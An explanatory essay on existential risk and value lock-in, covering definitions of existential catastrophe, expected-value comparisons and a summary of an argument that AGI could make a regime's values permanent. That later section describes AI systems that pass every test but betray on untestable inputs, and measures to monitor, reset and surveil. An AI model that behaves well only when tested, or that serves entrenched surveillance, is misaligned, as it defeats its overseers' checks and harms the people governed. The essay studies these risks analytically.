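# Bad value lock-in as an existential risk, and whether moral diversity is a reason for humanity to survive

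## The question and the terms it needs

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life early or permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future. Human extinction is the obvious example, but an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Humanity could survive but remain permanently under authoritarian values, or under goals that give no weight to the welfare of the people living under them. Writers on the subject call entering such a state lock-in, because civilisation would be extremely unlikely ever to leave it. How bad lock-in would be is a question of ethics and long-term strategy, and answering it largely requires comparing possible futures, most of them very long.

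The first scenario is extinction, in which humanity dies out in the next few centuries and nobody else ever settles the part of space that humans might have reached.

Under permanent misrule, by contrast, humanity survives for as long as the stars can support life and perhaps spreads to many star systems, but it lives under a regime that never falls and that makes life poor. There may be enormous numbers of people, but they have little freedom, and the regime either does not care how their lives go or wants things for them that they would never have chosen.

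In the replacement case, humanity dies out just as early as in the extinction case, but millions of years later another species arrives from elsewhere and settles the same region. Its members may live well or badly.

One question is whether permanent misrule should be classed with extinction. Under either, nearly everything that a free and flourishing civilisation could have achieved is lost. People are still alive under misrule, which might count for a good deal if their lives are worth living, but if their lives are bad enough, an empty universe might be preferable. Another question is whether replacement is as bad as extinction. Who comes later makes no difference to the humans who die, so the answer depends on what the newcomers do, which depends on what they value.

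Suppose the newcomers live exactly as well as humans would have, and in the same numbers. Human languages, music and family life would still be gone. Does the loss of one distinct civilisation matter when others exist, or does it matter only to those who were attached to it?

### Ranking futures

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than which. The best-known one in this debate is the total view. *The Saturation View* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the long-term future, defines it as the view that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total wellbeing. It doesn't matter on this view whose wellbeing it is. A replacement species would therefore fully make up for the loss of humanity if it lived as well as humans would have, in the same numbers and for as long.

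The total view also implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are superb. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, called this the Repugnant Conclusion and looked, without success, for a theory that avoids it and has no other unacceptable results. If lives under permanent misrule are barely worth living, and there are enough of them, the total view ranks that future above a short golden age. Other axiologies rank futures differently. If only average wellbeing counts, a second civilisation living at the same level as the first adds no value. If variety counts too, the second civilisation's value may depend heavily on whether it resembles the first.

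People choose actions that make some futures more likely than others, and the usual way to compare such actions is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at every later time. If survival without the world government is worth 100 and extinction is worth zero, rejecting the government has an expected value of 0.99 × 100, or 99, while accepting it gives a certain 95. The option that is safer against extinction therefore has the lower expected value, but it would have the higher one if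 the loss were 0.5% instead of 5%.

The method needs an axiology that measures how much better one outcome is than another, not just one that ranks them. It also needs probabilities for events that have never happened, so the probabilities in this literature are mostly degrees of belief. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) describes the relevant probability as roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on present evidence. In that sense, an empty cave is dangerous to someone who cannot tell whether it holds a hungry lion. Estimates of this sort can be reasonable and still be far off, and none of the numbers in this field deserve as much trust as an actuary's table.

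### Where values come from, and what they attach to

Moral realists hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone values, and anti-realists deny this. An anti-realist can still care deeply about the future and rank outcomes firmly, but does not think that someone with quite different values is thereby mistaken about the facts.

Parfit thought the dispute was unresolved, but offered a small argument against the sceptics. Suppose a falling rock will kill someone unless they move, and they want above all to survive. They have a reason to move, and people in every civilisation would have agreed. So, Parfit argued, there are some truths about reasons for acting, and the sceptic cannot dismiss moral reasons merely by saying that reasons are too odd to exist. The argument is limited, because an anti-realist can say that the reason to move comes from the wish to survive, and Parfit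 himself granted that it may not be a moral reason. He also suggested that morality could be partly objective, with true answers to some moral questions but not others.

The dispute has practical consequences for replacement. If there are moral truths, a species with no human ancestry might discover them, much as it might discover the prime numbers, though discovering them would not guarantee that it cared about them. If there are none, an alien civilisation's future is good or bad only by somebody's standard, and humans have to decide how widely to apply their own.

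Whatever the source of its value, something has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having for what it brings. Money is the usual example of instrumental value; Parfit remarks that only misers want to be rich as an ultimate aim. Freedom and variety are harder to classify. A society with many ways of life may explore more and learn faster, which is an instrumental reason to want variety. To test whether variety also has final value, we can imagine two worlds in which people fare equally well and learn equally fast, one varied and the other uniform, and ask whether the uniform one still lacks anything of value. The same test applies to the loss of humanity in a universe where other civilisations do well.

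### Why the long term carries so much weight

The modern discussion goes back to the last pages of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, where he compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to think the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

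He seems to have been right about most people. The Psychologist reported on a study that gave members of the British public a version of the comparison with 80% dead instead of 99%. In the group that ranked the plain version, fewer than a quarter judged the step to total extinction to be the greater one. This shows what people tend to think when asked without preparation, but it doesn't establish who has the better argument.

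Parfit's reason was that most of human history may still lie ahead. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. The survivors of the lesser war could rebuild and have nearly all of that time ahead of them. Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would mourn the happiness that would never exist. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness would mourn the science and art never produced and the just worldwide community never built. Both groups are thinking of what the survivors could achieve. His comparison of the wars leaves open what would follow if the remaining 1% rebuilt civilisation under permanent misrule.

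If a billion people can live sustainably on Earth for a billion years, and a normal life lasts about a century, the total is 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) lives, even without space travel. Bostrom uses this rough figure to estimate the value of a tiny reduction in existential risk. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as an action certain to save a million people.

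Space travel makes the figures far larger, though there is a limit. Space is expanding, and on the standard cosmological model the expansion is speeding up, so some galaxies are already too far away for anything leaving Earth now to reach. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region still within reach the affectable universe. Its radius is 16.5 billion light years at present distances, against 46.4 billion for the observable universe. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, less than 5% of the galaxies now observable lie inside it. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already outside it, and telescopes see them only by light that left them long ago. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years even the nearest neighbouring group of galaxies will be out of reach. He warns that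 cosmologists could still abandon the standard model, and that the limits would have to be recalculated if the expansion is not accelerating.

A vast number of stars remain within reach. *A Map of the Universe* gives about 2 × 10²¹ as the number that radio signals from Earth will ever pass, out of some 6 × 10²² in the observable universe. Spacecraft could reach fewer, because they travel more slowly than radio waves. An article on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reports a lower estimate by Bostrom of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars. The argument hardly depends on which figure is right, because even the lowest would make the Earth a negligible share of the places where people might live.

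### Bostrom's argument about delay and risk

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, in a paper on human extinction scenarios and related hazards. His wording, quoted in LessWrong's *Existential risk*, already covered the permanent and drastic curtailment of humanity's potential as well as humanity's destruction. A year later he connected the idea to the size of the universe.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) first estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, 10²³ people could live there at once. If a life lasts a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes more than 10¹³ lives. If minds can also run on computers, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives a second. The obvious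 conclusion for a utilitarian would be to develop technology as fast as possible.

Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future that a catastrophe would lose entirely. One per cent of a billion-year future is ten million years, so he estimates that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, reached a similar view by looking at the galaxies that move out of reach. Humanity's potential shrinks by only about one part in five billion each year, and at that rate a loss of one per cent takes some fifty million years. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later authors typically use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss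 from failed or flawed expansion rather than the loss from delay.

Bostrom's argument depends less on utilitarianism than one might think. It requires value to add up across people and not to fade with distance in time, though he allows some departure from both conditions. His conclusion holds even if diversity is one component of the good and a growing population yields less and less new diversity, as long as some other significant component keeps adding up. Forethought likewise argues that many moral views support strong longtermism, the position that the most important feature of today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future.

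A person-affecting view, by contrast, gives weight mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, so the lives that never begin are no loss to anyone. Each living person would lose perhaps forty years to extinction, by Bostrom's estimate, which puts the harm in the same range as that of world poverty and disease. He adds that this comparison changes if people now alive might survive long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy. A separate worry is that, if value has no upper limit, expected-value reasoning makes a minute chance of a sufficiently enormous future outweigh any certain good, however large. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many take it as a reason to doubt either that value is unlimited or that expected value should be used at such extremes.

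Two of Bostrom's assumptions bear on the three futures. He assumes that the lives in a settled supercluster would be worth living, because any civilisation able to settle it could probably also provide at least minimally good conditions. But a civilisation under permanent misrule would have the means to provide good conditions without the will to do so. Bostrom can reply that his concept of existential risk already includes a drastic loss of potential. The question is then which surviving futures count as such a loss. He also assumes that the supercluster would stay empty if humans did not settle it. He counts only the Virgo Supercluster, a small part of what humans might settle, and explains in a footnote that the larger the region, the less certain it is that no civilisation from elsewhere will have reached significant parts of it first.

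## How existential risk is defined to include bad futures

Whether permanent misrule counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on the definition, and writers have proposed several. All of them include a nuclear war that leaves nobody alive. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a harder case. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the whole world, and its technology makes it very likely to last until humans die out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. The takeover itself might be the existential catastrophe, or the catastrophe might come only when that last chance disappears.

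### Extinction

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with human extinction. Greaves finds two faults in it. First, humanity is bound to die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day run out of usable energy. If humans lasted until then, their end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. We have reason to fear only dying out early. Second, the definition treats the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* as a disaster no matter who comes next. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, imagines that over millions of years natural selection turns humans into a new species that is wiser, healthier and more altruistic. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, but hardly anyone would think something terrible had happened. Torres calls this the problem of good extinction.

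Greaves fixes both problems by referring to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. She writes "Earth-originating" rather than "on Earth" because it would not be a catastrophe if people left an uninhabitable Earth and lived equally well elsewhere.

The repaired definition still leaves out oppressive rule. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that nobody can escape. It rules for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano makes farming fail for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption. But most of the damage was done when the regime became impossible to remove, because after that something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. The definition also excludes Greaves's dictatorship for as long as people are alive, however small their chance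 of escape.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord still like the simple definition for its clarity, and they recommend saying "extinction risk" when one means the risk of extinction. Human extinction would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) classifies it as existential only on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects, because human descendants or other successors might carry civilisation on.

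### Loss of potential

Bostrom's 2002 definition was already broader, since it counted a drastic and lasting loss of potential alongside annihilation. A post for Convergence Analysis, a research group working on existential risk, compares it with his 2013 restatement, which specifies that the extinction must be premature and that the potential must be "for desirable future development". The word "premature" accounts for the fact that extinction is inevitable. The word "desirable" matters for bad futures because, without it, one could say that a cruel empire that filled the galaxy had fulfilled its potential by developing so much.

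In 2020 Ord shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which covers extinction because extinction is one way of destroying that potential. Ord treats every existential catastrophe as a kind of lock-in, in which humanity gets stuck with a bad set of futures. These futures may have no humans, humans without civilisation, or what he calls an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

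Bostrom's wording does not settle whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe if the new regime will probably, but not certainly, last. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that either answer is strange. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out something we should try to prevent for exactly the same reasons. If it is one, and rebels win four centuries later, then a supposedly permanent loss was temporary. In his book, Ord stipulates that a catastrophe can be existential even if "some remote chance of recovery" is left.

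The word "potential" still needs a definition. If humanity's potential is the value of the best future that remains possible, Greaves's dictatorship destroys none of it, because the best future is still possible, though it has become very unlikely. Greaves adds that on this reading even extinction might destroy no potential, since a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle bring humanity back, atom for atom.

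Another reading measures potential by how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course from now on. By this measure, a global dictatorship might destroy little potential, because the regime might end quickly if everyone, including the dictators, acted perfectly. But a dictatorship is a catastrophe largely because people will not act that way. We seem to want a measure that weighs each future by how likely it is, and Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, is equivalent to expected value.

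### Loss of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys most, or at least a large share, of the future's expected value.

To apply the definition to the dictatorship, suppose for simplicity that extinction and life under the regime are both worth 0, a free future is worth 100, and humanity would certainly have stayed free without the takeover. The takeover leaves only a 1% chance of a free future, so expected value falls from 100 to 0.01 × 100, or 1. This makes it an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, even if rebels later win. If the regime then ends all hope of rebellion, expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as another existential catastrophe, because it removes all the expected value that was left. If the rebels win instead, expected value rises from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt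 and Ord call this kind of event an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and suggest that the origin of life may have been one.

The takeover and the later loss of any chance of escape count as two catastrophes only if life under the regime is nearly worthless. If life under it is worth 5, expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or 5.95, and it falls to 5 when escape becomes impossible. The takeover has destroyed 94% of the original value, but losing the chance of escape destroys only 16% of the remainder, which is hardly a large fraction. How the harm is divided also depends on how likely escape is. If a worthless regime has a 1% chance of falling, the takeover does nearly all the harm. If it has an even chance, the takeover destroys 50 and losing the chance of escape destroys another 50, so resistance after the takeover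 would be worth as much as preventing it.

Greaves considers a definition that doesn't depend on probabilities, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that actually causes humanity to lose a large fraction of its future's value. The takeover would then have a 99% chance of being one, and people living shortly afterwards could not know whether it was. More strangely, helping someone across the road could be an existential catastrophe, if it changed who met whom and who was born, and so led to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves doesn't find this absurd. It gives nobody a reason to stop helping people across roads, because not helping might just as easily have the same result.

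If the definition uses expected value, it has to specify which probabilities count. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities, while Greaves leans towards the probabilities that an evaluator's evidence supports. In her example of secret lock-in, a dictatorship takes over and a resistance movement forms, expecting to win within a lifetime. The regime's technology has made it permanent, but only the inner circle knows. If the secret got out, people's estimates of the future's value would collapse. If we judged catastrophes by how much worse the future looks given the news, the discovery itself would be an existential catastrophe. It seems more natural to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and that people only found out later.

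Greaves gets this answer by asking what an event would cause instead of what it would be evidence for. The technical name for the operation is counterfactual imaging. Roughly, one goes through the ways the world might be, adds the event to each, and changes only what the event would bring about. If the regime was removable before people came to believe in its permanence, it is still removable afterwards, and they have been misled. The discovery therefore leaves the chance of escape where it was. Her definition can be put as an inequality, in which EV is the expected value of the future on present evidence, EV(C) is its expected value after imaging on an event C, and X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. C is an existential catastrophe if

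EV − EV(C) > α × (EV − EV(X)),

where α is a large fraction, such as 0.9. In other words, the event must be nearly as bad as extinction, or worse. Because the inequality compares one loss with another, it doesn't matter where on the scale one puts zero.

Greaves also takes seriously the option of using objective chances, which John F. Kennedy presumably had in mind when he put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The takeover in the secret lock-in case would then be the catastrophe because it lowers the real chance of recovery, whatever anyone believes. She hesitates because chemistry, psychology and political science describe the world at different levels, and it is unclear which level should determine the chances. On either version, the catastrophe in the 1% dictatorship case happens when the regime begins, provided that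 life under it is bad enough.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Bostrom's 2013 paper sorts existential catastrophes into four classes by when they occur relative to technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has close to the greatest productive power and control over nature that is feasible. The first is human extinction before maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair, perhaps because it never puts its technology to good use. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with excellent prospects but later loses them permanently.

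*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that stagnation is a slow form of extinction. A humanity that can never leave the Earth will die out far sooner than one that spreads through space, and nearly all the lost value comes from that early end, not from poorer lives before it. This seems right for a civilisation that has lost its technology or used up its easily mined fuel, but it would not be right for a regime that settled thousands of star systems and governed them all badly.

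An authoritarian regime can fall into any of Bostrom's three classes of existential risk other than human extinction. If it bans further research, the result is stagnation. If it takes power early and then develops every possible technology, the result is flawed realisation. If it overthrows a mature and flourishing civilisation, the result is subsequent ruination. Bostrom had already described such a regime in his 2002 paper, as a stable and intolerant world government, perhaps founded on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, that chooses to realise only a small part of the good its technology makes possible.

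Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias by who wants them. In the first kind, nobody wants the world they live in, but anyone who acts on a preference for a different one loses out to competitors, and people cannot coordinate to change the rules. In the enforced kind, a small group imposes its preferred world on everyone else, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In the desired kind, most people want the world they have but are mistaken to want it. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's examples of this kind, which include a world that never recognises some important form of harm, a world locked into a single fundamentalist religion, and a world in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel.

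Authoritarian values belong most obviously in the enforced group, but a regime can leave that group. After enough generations of schooling and censorship, its subjects may sincerely approve of it. Or its rulers may stop believing in it but maintain it because each fears the others, which makes it a dystopia that nobody wants.

Values that are indifferent to welfare can appear in all three groups. A market that nobody controls may drive people down to subsistence without anyone intending it. Rulers may care about monuments or conquest and not at all about how their subjects live. A contented public may fail to notice that some of the beings it creates can suffer. Bostrom describes a similar case under flawed realisation, in which machines replace people and build an impressive civilisation that contains no conscious experience.

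Desired dystopias are hard to recognise because nobody living in them complains, and there may be no war or coup to mark their arrival. Ord accepts this. He thinks that locking in the present state of the world would be an existential catastrophe if humanity could have done far better, and he compares it to parents' decision not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the long-term outcome may be catastrophic. For slow processes such as climate change, he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before the worst effects.

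The term is still used this broadly, though dystopias tend to be listed last. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, uses Bostrom's definition and describes the category as extinction, irrecoverable collapse and "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios".

### How much loss is drastic, and for how long

Ord leaves the threshold vague on purpose, but he says that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, and that 50% would also be reasonable. On the scale used above, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling counts as an existential catastrophe at the 90% threshold only if life under it is worth less than about 9, but at the 50% threshold if life under it is worth less than about 49. A regime under which the future is worth a quarter of a free one would therefore be an existential catastrophe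 at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% threshold. The strong world government in Forethought's bioweapons example, which lowered the value of civilisation by 5%, falls far short of both thresholds.

Convergence Analysis calls such smaller but lasting losses non-existential trajectory changes, and warns that "non-existential" does not mean "not important". This is easy to forget, because the term sorts losses into two categories even though their size varies continuously. If the future could hold 10¹⁶ good lives, a permanent loss of 40% of its value is equivalent to losing 4 × 10¹⁵ of them, yet it may not count as existential. The distinction affects decisions when people base rules on it, as Bostrom does with "maxipok", his advice to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

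*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, gives a different reason for thinking Bostrom sets the bar too high. It argues that those who commit genocide want to change the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human, which fits Bostrom's own phrase about a lasting constraint on potential. A defender of the definition can answer that even a monstrous crime may leave most of humanity's long-term potential intact and be no less monstrous for it. This assumes the survivors can make up for what the murdered people would have contributed. If distinct ways of life have a value that others cannot replace, the loss is larger than the defender allows, though it might still not be most of humanity's potential.

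Requiring permanence also causes problems. Torres points out that a disaster which crippled civilisation for a billion years, after which it recovered, would not strictly be permanent. The expected-value definitions count such a disaster if enough of the future is lost, but they also count some brief events. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, after which everything returns to normal. If the victims outnumber all the people who will ever live afterwards, the loss of value could match that of extinction. She accepts that one might add a condition of permanence to exclude this case, since the disasters that people really worry about reduce welfare across the whole future. This would make the concept somewhat narrower, but still good enough for discussing lock-in, as long as "permanent" means "extremely unlikely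 ever to end".

### Whose future it is

Bostrom and Ord both use "humanity" broadly. Bostrom includes descendants who have evolved or modified themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with present humans. Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons and moral argument, as another post for Convergence Analysis explains. Ord would also count any new moral agents that humans create as part of humanity.

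This breadth solves the problem of good extinction, but Torres thinks it creates a problem of bad extinction. Suppose scientists copy a religious extremist's mind onto a computer. It makes many copies of itself, which become far more intelligent than any human, kill everyone, settle the cosmos and live happily from then on. Earth-originating intelligent life survives with its potential apparently intact, so on Bostrom's definition there has been no existential catastrophe.

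Torres tentatively proposes to define the threatened group as the present population or any future population that we care about. This gives the expected verdict on the extremists, but it makes the concept depend on whom "we" happen to care about. A generation that cared only about people who shared its religion would have to regard the gradual loss of that religion as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom can instead appeal to the word "desirable" and ask whether a galaxy of happy zealots is a good outcome. Greaves similarly thinks that, from an impartial point of view, takeover by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe if that being is intelligent and sentient. She thinks even takeover by machines without feelings need not be one if they create many other beings whose lives go well. Murdering everyone alive would still be an atrocity, whatever one concluded about the long-term future.

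A further difficulty is that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans die out. It would be Earth-originating intelligent life, yet Bostrom wrote in 2009 that its fate would not strictly be part of the future of humanity. The definition could instead refer to the potential for value in the universe as a whole, but then human extinction might not count as an existential catastrophe if other beings were going to do well. Greaves and Convergence Analysis both keep the definition tied to humanity and its descendants. Convergence Analysis acknowledges that an existential catastrophe might then, in theory, not be overwhelmingly bad. Greaves's inequality has the same drawback. It uses extinction as its unit of measurement, so as long as the future is worth more with humanity than without it, extinction always scores as a total loss, even if newcomers would make up for nearly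 everything humans would have achieved.

### Whose idea of the good

A more basic objection is that the term "potential" depends on a contested view of what humanity is for. Torres notes that transhumanists, who hope to overcome present human limits with technology, may think of potential as growth and greater intelligence. An anarcho-primitivist may think that life will fulfil its potential when people return to hunting and gathering. Torres sees no fact that could settle the dispute. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that the usual definition rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share.

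One reply is that the definitions let each reader decide what counts as valuable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" refers to whatever we care about and want in the world, which need not be happiness or growth. The primitivist can use their definition and will get a different list of catastrophes. Greaves makes a related point about people who don't think early extinction would be very bad, for instance because humans do so much harm to other animals. They cannot use extinction as the benchmark, but they may well regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a disaster on the relevant scale. They would only need another way to measure it.

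Bostrom has a reply that depends less on agreement about values. He argues that because we may be badly wrong about what is worth achieving, we should preserve humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. Both extinction and lock-in destroy that ability. This gives anyone with some doubt about their values a reason to fear lock-in, even into values that look fairly good now. It won't persuade someone who is certain of their faith, because they would think a world permanently locked into it had fulfilled its potential.

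Cotton-Barratt and Ord have suggested, in correspondence that Greaves reports, that a definition without evaluative words might help people who disagree about values to agree on which events they are discussing. Greaves is not persuaded that this helps. A believer and a sceptic might both accept that the triumph of a single religion met the definition, but they would still disagree about whether it was bad.

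## How one set of values could become permanent

Misrule could become permanent only if a regime, or at least its values, survived everything that has brought regimes down in the past. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted twelve years. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a 2005 passage on the economics website Econlib, asks whether totalitarian states are short-lived by nature or by accident. If they are short-lived by nature, permanent misrule is hardly worth worrying about, but if by accident, future rulers might learn from past failures and last much longer.

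Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that one set of values could last. They argue that future technology could remove four things that have ended governments in the past.

### Why past regimes ended

Some regimes fell to outsiders. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Outsiders can also change a society without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns during its isolation, but it began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. According to Caplan, Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

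Rulers also grow old and die, and their successors may want something else. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Caplan thinks a totalitarian state can last only if it solves the problem of succession. He thinks this is hard while free countries exist, because future leaders will see them and may lose their commitment to totalitarianism. It is unclear how much ageing matters by itself. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways first.

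New technology also changes values, but more slowly. Farming brought large groups of people together and favoured hierarchy, which probably made people more accepting of it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread.

Finally, regimes fall to revolt. Sometimes the army or security forces turn on the government or stand aside while others do, and sometimes the rebels are strong enough to win even though the government's supporters stay loyal. A ruler can deal with strong rebels by having more force, but that doesn't solve the problem of forces that won't defend the government.

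### Preserving values without error

Finnveden and colleagues argue that once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, people could build an institution that pursues almost any goals they choose for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. In this argument, AGI is an AI system that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It need not be more intelligent than people.

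The institution would first need a record of its values detailed enough to apply to situations its founders never imagined. Writing is a poor way to keep such a record. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology, and they didn't write enough for anyone to work it out. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a whole-brain emulation, which is a working digital copy of a human brain, or an AI that had questioned the founders at length about how they would decide hard cases.

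The record must also survive copying. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a piece of data, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong before the next check. The majority will be wrong only if at least two copies fail, which has a probability of about three in a million. With five copies, the probability is about one in a hundred million. After each check, the institution repairs the faulty copies. The same method can protect computation with a manageable number of extra steps. A calculation of *w* steps takes a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w* when the checks are included.

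This works only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys everything on it at once, so the institution would keep copies in many distant places and replace any that it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Digital minds also don't have to age, which would solve the succession problem as long as the minds in charge still wanted what the founders wanted.

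### Carrying the values out faithfully

Nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of it. Human-level systems would be enough, so the founders would not have to control anything much smarter than themselves. An institution that already dominated the world could forbid rival AI systems, which would let it use slow, expensive ones that it had examined thoroughly. The AI's values would not have to match the founders' exactly, either. The founders might prefer an AI that mostly agreed with them to a long chain of human heirs, because the AI would never have to hand over power.

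If aligned AI systems ran the army, the police and the economy, the regime would have no human supporters who could turn on it. This is meant to rule out revolt by supporters, the more dangerous kind, but it works only if the systems are loyal and stay loyal.

AGIs might not stay loyal, because they would have to keep learning. Error correction protects data from random damage, but it doesn't stop an AGI from changing its mind when it processes new experience correctly. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AGI's values are like this too, learning could shift them. The meaning of a goal can also become unclear as the world changes. For example, an AGI with orders to preserve democracy might have to decide whether a thousand digital copies of one person should get a thousand votes.

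For hard decisions, the institution could start up an unaltered copy of the original mind and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also start several copies and give them the arguments in different orders. If their verdicts depended on the order, that would suggest that something other than the original values was affecting them. The institution would reset the systems doing everyday work to a tested state as often as possible, and other systems would supervise them and test them in simulated crises.

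A disloyal system could behave well in every test and betray the institution only when it met an input that the testers could not produce, such as the factors of an extremely large number, which are easy to check but very hard to find. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising a system closely whenever it meets such an input, and developing tools that read its goals directly from its internal workings. They think an institution willing to pay for such tools could more likely than not develop them, but they acknowledge considerable uncertainty.

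If all this failed, an institution could avoid whatever made its systems' values unstable by banning certain ideas, stopping all work in philosophy, or halting technological progress. Values that could not withstand careful thought might therefore last as long as the institution prevented such thought. Institutions that allowed it might all end up with similar values. In that case, the claim that almost any values could be made permanent would hold only for institutions that prevented careful thought.

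Resetting and testing minds this way might also be deeply wrong if those minds can suffer. Finnveden and colleagues discuss the practice anyway, partly because an unscrupulous regime might not care whether it is wrong.

### Preventing disruption

The last step assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and no freer neighbours to make its officials doubt the system. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such a government could arise if enough of the world's powers wanted it, not that it will.

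Dominance is also supposed to protect a regime from disruption by new technology. At technological maturity, there would be no major inventions left to make. Before then, an invention might favour people with different values, but it is hard to see how it could help a powerless group overcome a regime with as many loyal AI workers and soldiers as it needed.

Ordinary people might still rebel, so the institution would watch them. In the most extreme version, a separate AGI would watch each person all the time. Finnveden and colleagues argue that even this would be affordable. In 2022, renting computer hardware with probably at least the processing power of a human brain cost about ten dollars an hour, and they expect prices to fall. Much less surveillance might be enough, as long as nobody could build weapons of mass destruction, set up a rival power, or escape into unsettled parts of space.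 Their main doubt is about computer security, since a very centralised world might have a flaw that somebody could exploit everywhere at once.

Natural disasters matter more over such long periods than over a century. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that the risk of a natural existential catastrophe this century is about one in 10,000. If the risk per century stayed the same for a million years, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be 63%. The argument therefore depends on an AI civilisation being much sturdier than ours, and there are reasons to think it would be. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops. Machines running on nuclear power would not need crops or catch diseases. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but by then the institution could have spread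 to other stars.

### How confident the argument is

Finnveden and colleagues consider their argument's steps on preserving values and preventing disruption solid, but are somewhat less certain about the step on carrying those values out. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident that stability is possible for a civilisation that stays on Earth and lasts for millions of years, because it could stop developing. Over trillions of years, they expect alien civilisations to be the most likely source of disruption. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

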